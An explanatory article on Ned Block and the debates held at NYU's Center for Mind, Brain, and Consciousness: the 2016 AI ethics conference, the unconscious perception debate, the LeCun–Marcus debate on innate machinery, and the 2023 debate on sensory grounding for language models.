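# Ned Block and the AI debates at NYU's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness

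## What is the center, and what does Ned Block do there?

The philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers direct the Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, a research center at New York University (NYU). Much of its public work consists of debates and conferences on questions that involve both philosophy and the sciences of the mind. Since 2016, several have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI).

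Block, born in 1942, is an American philosopher of mind. According to his website, he studied physics and philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1971 under Hilary Putnam. Putnam had helped found functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its pattern of causes and effects. Block became one of its critics. He taught at MIT, where he chaired the philosophy program, and moved to NYU in 1996.

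Many later arguments about conscious machines rely on a distinction that Block (1995) drew in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* between two things people call consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to taste something or to be in pain. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content, across the whole system, for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action.

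His main example is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some patients with a blind region in their field of view. An experimenter flashes a vertical line there and asks what the patient saw. The patient says "Nothing" but guesses reliably when made to choose between vertical and horizontal. Such patients do not use the information unprompted, so several writers had inferred that experience must make information usable. Block objected that the patient lacks both kinds of consciousness, experience and access. Access obviously helps with reasoning, so the case gives no separate evidence of what experience contributes. He allowed that experience might still play a role, like the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical machine could run the same calculations without water, but the hydraulic one still uses water to run them.

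### The center and its program

The NYU Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness says it works on "foundational issues in the mind-brain sciences". It draws on philosophy, psychology, neuroscience, linguistics and computer science. It hosts postdoctoral fellows, runs regular research workshops and stages debates between leading researchers. Its earliest listed event, on 24 October 2012, was a lecture by Giulio Tononi, a sleep and consciousness researcher at the University of Wisconsin. The center announced it as the *NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness Inaugural Lecture*. Autumn 2012 is therefore the most likely starting date, although an inaugural lecture can come some months after a founding.

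The debates address yes-or-no questions, usually with two to five speakers on a stage at NYU, and often last two hours. The center deliberately mixes disciplines. In 2018, it invited two philosophers, a neuroscientist and a neurologist to debate whether hierarchical predictive coding explains perception. The theory holds that the brain perceives by predicting its own input and correcting the errors.

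The selection below draws on the center's *Past Events* and *Upcoming Events* pages, with one workshop added from the site of *Computational Consciousness Science*.

| Date | Event | Subject | Center's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2012 | Lecture: Consciousness as Integrated Information | Consciousness | Own event |
| 6–7 December 2013 | Conference: The Brain Mapping Initiatives | Neuroscience | Joint, with NYU's Center for Bioethics |
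| 4 February 2016 | Debate: Are There Innate Concepts? | Concepts | Own event |
| 14–15 October 2016 | Conference: The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | **AI** | Joint, with the Center for Bioethics |
| 17 April 2017 | Debate: Is There Unconscious Perception? | Perception | Own event |
| 5 October 2017 | Debate: Does AI Need More Innate Machinery? | **AI** | Own event |
| 17–18 November 2017 | Conference: Animal Consciousness | Animals | Joint, with the Center for Bioethics and NYU Animal Studies |
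| 8 May 2018 | Debate: Does Hierarchical Predictive Coding Explain Perception? | Perception | Own event |
| 24 October 2019 | Debate: Is Activity in Prefrontal Cortex Important for Conscious Perception? | Consciousness | Own event |
| 13 October 2022 | Talk: Are Large Language Models Sentient? | **AI** | Co-sponsor only |
| 24 March 2023 | Debate: Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding? | **AI** | Co-sponsor only |
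| 25–26 March 2023 | Conference: The Philosophy of Deep Learning | **AI** | Co-sponsor only |
| 22–25 June 2023 | 26th meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness | Consciousness | Organizer |
| 28 February–1 March 2025 | Infant Consciousness Conference | Infants | Own event |
| 1 August 2026 | Workshop: Computational Consciousness Science | Computational models of consciousness | Named on the event's site |

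AI is a recurring interest of the center but not its main business. The center held one of the five AI events in the table alone and one with the bioethicists, and it co-sponsored the other three. Another NYU group, the Mind, Ethics, and Policy program, organized the 2022 talk.

Block shares the post of director with Chalmers, which does not by itself mean that he organized any particular event. The PhilEvents calendar entry *The Brain Mapping Initiatives* lists him on the organizing committee of the 2013 conference. In 2016 he was one of three organizers of the AI ethics conference and chaired two of its sessions, a role close to a moderator's. In April 2017 he was a speaker. The published speaker lists for the AI events include Chalmers in 2022 and 2023, but none of them include Block.

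### The 2016 conference on the ethics of AI

In October 2016, Block organized a conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence with Chalmers and S. Matthew Liao, a bioethicist at NYU. On the center's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* page, they listed privacy and bias as current problems, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as near-term ones, and whether a machine with human-level intelligence would itself have moral standing as a longer-term one. The program, which includes abstracts, lists five sessions of talks and a closing panel (NYU, 2016).

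Chalmers chaired the opening session. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, spoke on the politics of developing general AI, and Yann LeCun, of NYU and Facebook, gave a talk titled "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" Block then chaired an afternoon session on specific technologies. Peter Asaro asked whether it is permissible to delegate the decision to kill to a weapon that is not under meaningful human control. Kate Devlin discussed sex robots, and Vasant Dhar discussed the data that cars collect. Adam Kolber, a law professor, discussed TheDAO, an organization that ran on blockchain contracts until someone exploited a bug to drain more than $60 million from it. Some people held that the hacker had only followed the contract as coded, but Kolber argued that code should not always count as law.

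In the session on building morality into machines, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that engineers should not build it in. He argued that general learning processes had turned out to be much more powerful than most people imagined, in infants as well as in AI, so engineers should ask instead what starting capacities and experiences would let a machine learn to be moral. He was taking one side of a dispute that LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus debated at the center a year later.

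The sharpest disagreement came on the Saturday. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that it is pointless to ask who will control artificial general intelligence until someone solves alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. He expected this to be hard even for a well-chosen task, and he thought avoiding an arms race should take priority over almost everything else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted the whole field to shift to building provably beneficial systems. Steve Petersen was more hopeful. He argued that if nobody can write a complex final goal into a superintelligence by hand, the system will have to work out its own goals, and so reason about them. Software that can copy itself and swap memories will also find no sharp line between its own goals and those of others. He thought this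 should push its reasoning toward impartiality, and that impartial reasoning about goals is plausibly just ethics. The step to impartiality is the weak part of his argument, because a system might see no boundary between itself and its copies and still give no weight to human beings.

Block also chaired the session on the moral status of AI systems. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that there could be AIs that differ from humans in no morally relevant respect, and that such AIs would deserve similar consideration. People would probably owe them something extra for having made them, as parents do their children. Schwitzgebel and Garza concluded that designers should make AIs that provoke reactions in users that fit the AIs' real moral status, and that nobody should build an AI whose status is unclear. Their argument does not require that any existing machine qualifies, but it does require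 some way of telling whether one does. John Basl and Ronald Sandler doubted that researchers would recognize an AI that deserved moral consideration, and proposed oversight committees like those that protect other research subjects. Liao asked whether an AI could hold rights, and whether its moral status could exceed a human being's.

### Is there unconscious perception?

Six months later Block himself debated Ian Phillips, a philosopher then at Oxford, alongside the psychologists Marisa Carrasco, Hakwan Lau and Megan Peters. The center has published two dates for the debate, 17 April 2016 and 17 April 2017. The later one is right, because the center announced the debate for a Monday and 17 April 2016 was a Sunday.

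The best guide to the dispute is *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016), in which Phillips and Block argue the point in eight alternating parts. Both accept that the brain handles a great deal of visual information without any experience. They disagree about whether seeing, of the same basic kind as ordinary conscious seeing, ever happens without experience. In a convincing case of unconscious seeing, the person must have no experience of the thing, and the representation of it must belong to the person and not just to some part of the visual system.

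Phillips thinks that most of the evidence fails one test or the other. He questions reports of seeing nothing by using signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity to a stimulus (d′) from their criterion (c), the strength a signal must reach before they will say "yes". A cautious subject with a dim experience may say "no". Phillips had already challenged Block's use of patients with neglect, a disorder of attention that follows brain damage, in *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016), so in the exchange Block chose continuous flash suppression, a method that works on healthy people. One eye is shown a bright patchwork that changes about ten times a second, and for several seconds the subject sees nothing of the picture shown to the other eye.

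They argued longest over an experiment that Jiang, Costello and colleagues published in 2006. The experimenters showed one eye two flickering patchworks, left and right of a central point, and showed the other eye a photograph of a nude on one side and a jumble of fragments of nudes on the other. Immediately afterwards a faint striped patch appeared, and the subject had to say which way it tilted. People judge the tilt better where they are paying attention, so their accuracy on each side indicated where their attention had gone. The experimenters excluded the data of anyone who noticed any difference between left and right. Among the rest, attention moved roughly in line with sexual preference. The invisible nude men usually repelled the attention of heterosexual men, whereas heterosexual women and gay men tended to be drawn or indifferent.

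For Block, this meets both tests. The subjects were unaware of the nudes, and sexual preferences belong to a person rather than a subsystem of the visual brain. Phillips is willing to grant that the pictures were invisible and that attention moved, but he denies that the person perceived them. He argues that pupils also widen in step with sexual preference, which nobody considers something a person does, and that attention too can be a reflex, perhaps one that bypasses the cortex. Block answered that the pupil is not so simple, since a recent review had found that attention, context and imagery affect its responses to light. He also admitted that he knew of no other result in which personal preferences showed so strongly in unconscious perception.

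More data of this sort would not settle the dispute, because Phillips and Block disagree about what would make a representation the person's own. Phillips looks for availability to "central, coordinating agency" and sees no positive reason to attribute the representation to the person without it. Such availability is close to what Block calls access consciousness, so anyone who uses it as the test will find few cases of perception without access, whatever the experiments show. Block treats it as one sign among several.

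*Does unconscious perception really exist?*, a 2017 paper by Peters, Kentridge and colleagues, including both men, continues a symposium at ASSC20, a conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. It is not a record of the NYU debate, which took place after the journal received the manuscript on 24 March. The paper does show how far Block had moved. He now called the debate over unconscious perception misdirected, including much of his own contribution, because everyone had been trying to remove the conscious part of a perception and see what was left. He looked instead for unconscious elements within conscious seeing. When a brain-damaged patient known as DF looks at a slot, she sees a blob with no orientation, and she does little better than chance at turning a card to match it. But when asked to post the card through the slot, she does so almost as accurately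 as anyone else. Block argued that because her visual system represents the angle and this guides her hand, the representation is hers, although she has no experience of it.

Phillips compared this kind of fine control to an automatic pilot, where the person chooses the target and the visual system does the rest. Peters cited an experiment she had run with Lau. They showed people two intervals, only one of which contained a faint, masked target, and asked them to identify the target in both and then bet on which answer was right. As soon as people could identify the target better than chance, they could also bet well, so the experiment found no unconscious perception. That result counts against the stripping method Block had just given up, but it doesn't affect the evidence from DF.

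Block conceded more on whether the perception belongs to the person or to a subsystem. He now regarded his signs of the personal level, such as preferences, as "useful postulations" rather than facts about where the boundary lies. This weakens his argument from the invisible nudes, and it is also awkward for Phillips, who needs a boundary between the person and the subsystem at least as much as Block does.

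## Does AI need more innate machinery? What the 2017 debate was about

At the 2016 conference, Peter Railton had expected general learning to provide most of what a machine needs to be moral. On 5 October 2017, the center hosted a two-hour debate at NYU's law school between Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus on the wider question of whether AI needs more innate machinery. LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between their units. Marcus, who had founded the company Geometric Intelligence, was a critic of deep learning.

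The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* as a "nature-nurture" debate about AI. LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most. Marcus held that deep learning systems would remain limited without much more innate machinery (structure that a system has before it learns anything), especially machinery specific to domains such as language or physical objects. The center compared this to the old dispute in cognitive science between nativists, who think the brain relies on a lot of such machinery, and empiricists, who think it relies mainly on general learning. The parallel is useful but loose, because psychologists want to know what infants start with, while engineers can choose what to build into a machine. A machine might manage without something that every child has.

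According to Marcus, Chalmers moderated the debate. The center named Block only as one of its directors. The evening was friendly. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls opening with a list of points he and LeCun agreed on, which LeCun had approved earlier that day.

### Marcus's case against the blank slate

Three months later, Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, developed his side of the debate into a paper. He treats the cognition of any person or machine as a function of four things:

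cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. Marcus cites mathematical results showing that neither *a* nor *r* can be zero, because every learner must generalize from its examples in some way, and no single way works best for every problem. The disagreement is therefore over how much to build in and how specific it should be.

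Marcus took as his test case the best evidence for the other side, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. DeepMind described it as "starting *tabula rasa*", and Marcus answered by listing what its makers had built in. The program started with the rules of Go and the layout of the board. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on which ones turn out well. Its network had convolutional layers, which recognize the same pattern anywhere on the board. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. DeepMind left out this use of symmetry when the successor program AlphaZero played chess, where it would have hurt performance, and Marcus points out that people made that choice.

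DeepMind had admitted to supplying the rules, so Marcus's objection is more a criticism of the phrase "tabula rasa" than of the achievement. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried its earlier Atari system on Go and failed. That system had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific representations beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, so he inferred that AlphaGo's success came partly from its extra structure. This is plausible, but he had no record of such a trial, and the two systems differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which additions mattered.

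At the debate, Marcus had proposed ten things that AI might need from the start. He drew them from his own book *The Algebraic Mind* and from the work of Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist who argues that infants have "core knowledge" of a few domains:

- representations of objects
- structured representations, built up from parts as an algebraic formula is
- operations over variables, so that a rule can apply to cases never seen before
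- a distinction between a type and its instances (dogs, and this dog)
- representations of sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
- affordances, or what an object allows someone to do with it
- contiguity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, the ability to recognize a pattern wherever it appears
- the weighing of costs against benefits

Marcus later thought he should have added time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. He draws on biology and psychology for evidence that living things start with a good deal built in. For example, newborns can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and some animals walk within moments of birth. Marcus acknowledges that this does not settle what machines need. He calls his positive argument the weaker half of the paper, because nobody had searched systematically for the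 kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

### LeCun's case for learning the structure

According to Marcus, when Chalmers pressed LeCun about the list at NYU, LeCun replied that none of its ten items needed to be innate. LeCun explained this view more fully on 2 February 2018 at Stanford, in a discussion with Christopher Manning, a computer scientist who works on language. The moderator published a summary of that discussion (See 2018).

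At Stanford, LeCun called built-in structure a "necessary evil". He argued that any structure embodies an assumption that will be wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete. In his view, devices such as convolution mainly help with training, and a similar network without them would work just as well if trained for longer. He wanted machines to learn by constantly predicting "everything from everything", with no labels and no set task. A system that could do this well would find the structure for itself. He gave the example of the brain, which has no innate convolution but still learns to detect edges at different angles, much as a convolutional network does.

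Manning thought structure was a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data and at a more abstract level. With enough data and computing power, he said, a crude learner can succeed through "glorified nearest neighbor learning", and researchers lose the incentive to build a better one. He also admitted that designers often guess the structure wrong. Networks with grammar's recursive form built in had shown mixed success.

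LeCun's claim about longer training concedes more to Manning than it seems to. If the goal is a finished system and computing power is cheap, the extra training hardly matters. But for a child, or a robot that breaks when it falls, the amount of experience needed is most of the problem.

### Convolution, an example for both sides

LeCun's best-known design shows what they were arguing about. A network layer might turn a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels into 1,024 new values, with one unit for each pixel. The number of weights the layer must learn depends on how the designer wires it.

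| Wiring | Weights to learn | What the designer has assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit connects to every pixel | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 | Nothing about the layout of the image |
| Each unit sees a 3 by 3 patch | 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 (slightly fewer at the edges) | Neighboring pixels belong together |
| All units share one 3 by 3 filter | 9 | Also, a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears |

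The last row is convolution. (One filter detects only one kind of pattern, so real networks use many.) The fully connected layer could learn to do the same thing by setting most of its million weights to zero and making the rest match, but it would have to learn from examples what the designer of the convolutional layer wrote in.

Marcus can therefore cite convolution as innate machinery that made deep learning practical, and it supplies translational invariance, one of his ten items. He also quotes LeCun's own conclusion, in a 1989 paper, that "generalization goes up" as designers build in more knowledge. LeCun can reply that the nine numbers are still learned from data, and that the assumption behind them suits almost any image and contains nothing about faces or chairs. The center's announcement is consistent with both positions, since its title refers to innate machinery, which includes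 convolution, but its description refers to domain-specific machinery, which makes convolution a much weaker example for Marcus.

LeCun guessed at Stanford that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. By 2025 his own group had largely stopped using them. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, used a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and learns from data which patches are relevant to which others. Like a convolutional network, it applies the same learned weights to every patch, but it mostly does without fixed neighborhoods.

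### What a system needs in order to perform well

Marcus had predicted that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. In 2020, DeepMind's MuZero played both with less built in than the board-game programs. It learned the rules, the most game-specific part of Marcus's inventory, which those programs had been given. It kept their built-in tree search, a general procedure for looking ahead that the Atari system had lacked. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites MuZero as proof that a learned internal simulation can fully replace the real environment in video games and in Go.

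Large language models, neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, are a harder test for Marcus. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a 2022 reply to LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, he sorted systems into those that start with machinery for manipulating symbols, those that can acquire it through learning, and those that never reliably acquire it. He put the deep learning systems of the time in the last group, noting that one of the best still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

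Four years later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote about an OpenAI model that keeps symbolic notes on the environments it explores. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out how unfamiliar game-like environments operate. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, and 99% with a new harness, the software that connects a model to its task. In one environment, the model wrote a compact record of the lengths of the mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but warned that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

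Marcus can fairly claim to have been right about symbols, which he defended for years when many deep learning researchers wanted to get rid of them. But the result is evidence against his view on innateness. Astra appears to belong in his middle group, with systems that learn to manipulate symbols, although he notes that outsiders know little about how it works. In 2022 he insisted that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". That is right, but in saying so he conceded LeCun's claim at NYU that the symbols need not be there at the start.

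The builders of such models still add a great deal, though much of it lies outside the network. Dupoux and colleagues describe a pipeline in which engineers choose and clean the data, then train the model in a long phase of predicting text and a separate phase of learning from human feedback. Builders also add a harness, which raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 percentage points. None of this resembles Spelke's core knowledge, but it does mean that a high score depends on more than a general learner and its data.

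A small experiment from 2026 took the opposite approach. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program with no neural network that searches for rules using built-in pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It solved 13% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of abstract reasoning, at $0.000035 per task. When they combined it with a leading neural system, the pair did better than either alone. The low cost supports Marcus's argument that the right innate structure saves effort. But 13% is a low score, and the programmers chose the built-in knowledge with this family of puzzles in mind.

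### What a system needs in order to learn as children do

Infants expect objects to keep existing when hidden and to keep their shape. Spelke's school takes this as evidence of core knowledge, and Marcus's list includes individuals that persist over time. Garrido and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn such expectations from video. Their model, V-JEPA, is trained on videos with parts masked out. It learns to predict an abstract summary of the missing parts rather than their pixels, and it learns how to form that summary as well. The researchers then showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured its "surprise" as the distance between what it predicted and what came next. They counted the model as correct if the impossible clip produced more surprise.

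V-JEPA scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, where guessing gives 50%, and 66% and 62% on two others. Untrained copies of the network stayed near chance. The researchers concluded that an understanding of intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. For object permanence, the results are strong evidence against the claim that a machine must have the concept built in. But the model did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid things can pass through each other. A system that predicted pixels also stayed close to chance, which suggests that the designers' choice of what to predict mattered a great deal. The model also learned more slowly than a child. One version did well with only 128 hours of unique video, but it replayed them until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years.

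Much of that result did not hold on a harder test. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used IntPhys2, which has more realistic scenes and moving cameras. People score about 96% on it. A newer V-JEPA, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues trained another on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children, and it scored 50%. Neither the quantity of video nor its likeness to a child's view made much difference. A nativist could say that the models lack something innate, but Su and colleagues suspect that they lack action, since children move and handle things while they watch. They also note that their recordings cover only a small part of what a child sees. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

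LeCun has moved toward built-in structure, at least in his stated plans. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and is building "world models" at his new company, AMI. Marcus has long doubted that making language models bigger would be enough, and in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* he complains that LeCun now presents this idea as his own.

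In their 2026 paper, Dupoux and colleagues write that no animal starts from a randomly wired network. They propose a learner with one system for learning by observation, another for learning by action, and a hardwired controller that determines when each operates. The controller responds to signals such as prediction error and pain, and to things that evolution has equipped a species to notice, such as a direct gaze or a looming object. Their proposal differs greatly from the view that nothing on Marcus's list need be innate, although the controller mostly governs how the system learns and contains little knowledge of the world.

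The remaining difference is over where the structure should come from. Marcus would like to build in as much existing knowledge as possible. Dupoux and colleagues would leave it to simulated evolution, in which people design only the environments and the measure of success, and the starting state of each new learner improves over many generations. Marcus had answered a version of this proposal in 2018, when he argued that evolution is a way of building prior knowledge into a creature, not an alternative to having it. That seems correct about the individual learner, but the difference still matters to an engineer, because a designer who relies on evolution does not have to know in advance which concepts a mind needs. The method would take a lot of computation, since each simulated lifetime counts as a single data point and millions would be needed. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous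 learners of this kind are probably decades away.

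## Do language models need sensory grounding? What the 2023 events argued

At an NYU debate in 2017, LeCun argued that a machine could learn nearly everything it needs. On 24 March 2023 he took part in another NYU debate, on whether it could learn this from text alone. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced the question as *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Sensory grounding is a connection, through perception, between a system's symbols and the world. LeCun, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning, all of NYU, answered yes. Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick of Brown and Google, and the psychologist Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison answered no.

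A two-day conference on the philosophy of deep learning followed. Its website, The Philosophy of Deep Learning (2023), lists Block, Chalmers and Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia, as organizers of both the conference and the debate. Block had also helped to organize the 2016 conference. The center co-sponsored both 2023 events with a Columbia program.

In the blog post *my question on the debate on whether language models require sensory grounding* (2023), an audience member complains that nobody clearly defined understanding and that the evening felt like a series of separate talks. Chalmers did try to address the ambiguity in his slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), by distinguishing two senses of the word. To "b-understand" is to behave as if one understands, and to "e-understand" is to have the experience of understanding.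 He thought that current models might b-understand without e-understanding, and that whether they e-understand depends on whether they are conscious. Beyond that, he said, whether they really understand becomes a verbal question at some point.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols that a computer manipulates by their form alone could come to mean something. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. According to Chalmers (2023) in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Harnad and others concluded that symbols need a causal connection to the world through the senses, so that the symbol "RED" gets its meaning from seeing red.

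In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus has never seen land, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and reply in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sensitive enough test, because it cannot "connect its utterances to the world".

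As a prediction about behavior, this now looks wrong, since language models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the training text covers bears at length, while the octopus had only small talk. But they would then be conceding that enough text can make up for missing senses, at least in behavior. That would leave open whether the models mean anything by their advice.

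### Why text might not be enough

Browning and LeCun had published their case in 2022, in the essay Marcus replied to. They wrote that a language model has no body and no lasting world around it, so its knowledge "begins and ends with more words" and its common sense is shallow.

Lake's published view is a more qualified yes. In a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gregory Murphy, he argued that word meaning needs grounding in perception and action, in both people and AI systems. The claim is limited to word meaning and doesn't cover all thought, and it allows that a machine could have this grounding. Wai Keen Vong, also of NYU, presented a poster at the conference on a machine with some of it, a neural network trained on video and speech from a camera worn by a single child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Vong reported that the network learned from tens of noisy examples per word to match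 many words to the things they name, and that it could recognize very different-looking examples of those things. The network used generic mechanisms, so the result supports the empiricist side of the 2017 debate. But the experiment could not show that a system without images would fail to learn what the words mean.

LeCun's main argument is about quantity. He gave the figures a year after the debate in a lecture at Harvard. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, estimated that a language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes per second:

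16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count, the child has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn about the physical world never gets into text, because people don't need to tell one another what they all know.

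That answer is better than the arithmetic. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour still receives 72 billion bytes. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data but still learn to talk and reason, although LeCun could point out that he credits touch with a similar capacity. A lot of sensory data is not enough either, since V-JEPA did little better than guessing on the harder physics test despite training on so much video.

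LeCun also qualified his answer of yes. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in "some reality", which could be simulated. He thinks language models lack a rich environment, and a machine might get that without eyes or ears.

### Could a mind without senses think?

Chalmers's answer to the debate's question was "no, but". He had given the full argument in January 2023, in his presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association. It is directed at this inference:

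1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers attacks the second premise, which he takes to mean that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. A single possible exception would refute it. He calls such an exception a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses and has no mental imagery.

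In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers admits that the floating man is not quite a pure thinker, since he has senses that he is not using. He therefore asks the reader to imagine an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems incoherent, and Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

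One such reason would be the discovery that all thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses. Chalmers goes through several theories that might support this. He finds each plausible for some thoughts, but it would threaten his position only if it held for all of them. The concept of red may well be partly a sensory representation, but the psychological evidence suggests that the concept of two is not. Hilary Putnam, Block's doctoral supervisor, argued that having the concept of water depends on a connection to actual water, but his argument gives no reason to think that arithmetic depends on anything similar.

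Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would be severely limited. It could not fully grasp what *red*, *loud* or *painful* mean, or what it is to dance. It could understand space mathematically but not as people experience it. It could not think about Barack Obama or water, because it has no causal connection to either, though it could think of "whatever is causing this thought". It would still have logic, mathematics, concepts of itself and of cause and effect, and abstract hypotheses about the structure of the outside world.

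Language removes some of these limits. If a pure thinker could also exchange text with people, the name "Obama" would reach it through a chain of speakers going back to him. Chalmers thinks this would let it think about Obama, just as people think about historical figures they know only from books. It would still have only a partial grasp of red. He argues only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models, not that they think. He leaves aside other objections, including the argument that thought requires biology, for which he cites Block. He also thanks Block for comments on the paper.

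The arithmetic machine is the weak point in Chalmers's case. Anyone who shares Harnad's worry will deny that it judges anything about numbers and will say that it only rearranges numerals. Chalmers can reasonably ask why numbers in particular should need grounding in the senses, but the question shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter. He calls his case a "brisk overview" and not a decisive argument.

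Chalmers's conclusion is also compatible with much of what LeCun believes. Even if senses are unnecessary in principle, a machine without them could still fail to learn enough about the world. Like LeCun, Chalmers also considers how minds get started, and he thinks a human born without any senses, including bodily ones, would very probably never develop the ability to think.

### What models learn from text

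Chalmers disagrees with LeCun about how much text can teach. He pointed out that in OpenAI's tests on exams such as those for law school, GPT-4 usually scored about the same with and without image training. He argued that a powerful text-only model should do as well as one trained on images if someone described the full contents of every training image in words. LeCun could accept that and still object that nobody has written those descriptions.

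The main experimental support for Chalmers's side comes from Pavlick and her colleagues. A language model represents each color word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Their studies suggest that a model trained on text about colors arranges these points in nearly the same way as a model that also trains on images. The same holds for words for spatial directions. Lupyan has made a related argument that people blind from birth can learn a good deal about how things look from the way others talk.

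Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, reported a similar result at the conference. According to the program of The Philosophy of Deep Learning, he compared three language models with two computer vision systems and found that the language models' representations converged toward the structure of the vision systems' representations. He concluded that learning what words mean may not require grounding. One objection was that the training text contains computer code and tables, which might provide some grounding. Søgaard thought this played a minor role at most, since simpler systems that learn only from how words occur together also show the effect.

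These results do show that text contains a lot of information about how colors and objects relate to one another. Chalmers's argument would also lead us to expect this, because he allows a mind without senses to know the structure of color but not what red looks like. The results will not persuade someone who thinks that the look of red is part of the word's meaning.

Patrick Butlin, then at Oxford, had a different reason for doubting that language models understand, but he was less sure of it by the time of the conference. He had argued that a model cannot understand the word "skin" because its task involves only the word, so the properties of actual skin are irrelevant to the task. He now saw that information about skin could help a system predict text about skin. Further training on human feedback also makes it harder to say what a model's task is, and there are many things that people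 themselves only ever talk about. Butlin did not think these objections refuted his argument, but he no longer thought general principles about meaning could settle the question.

More recent experiments show where people and models differ. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models a task that psychologists had given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, the model had to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and bodily, emotional, social, and purely verbal kinds, then measured how far models and people gave the same kinds of answer to the same words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models relied too heavily on verbal associations and mentioned feelings too rarely,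 and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

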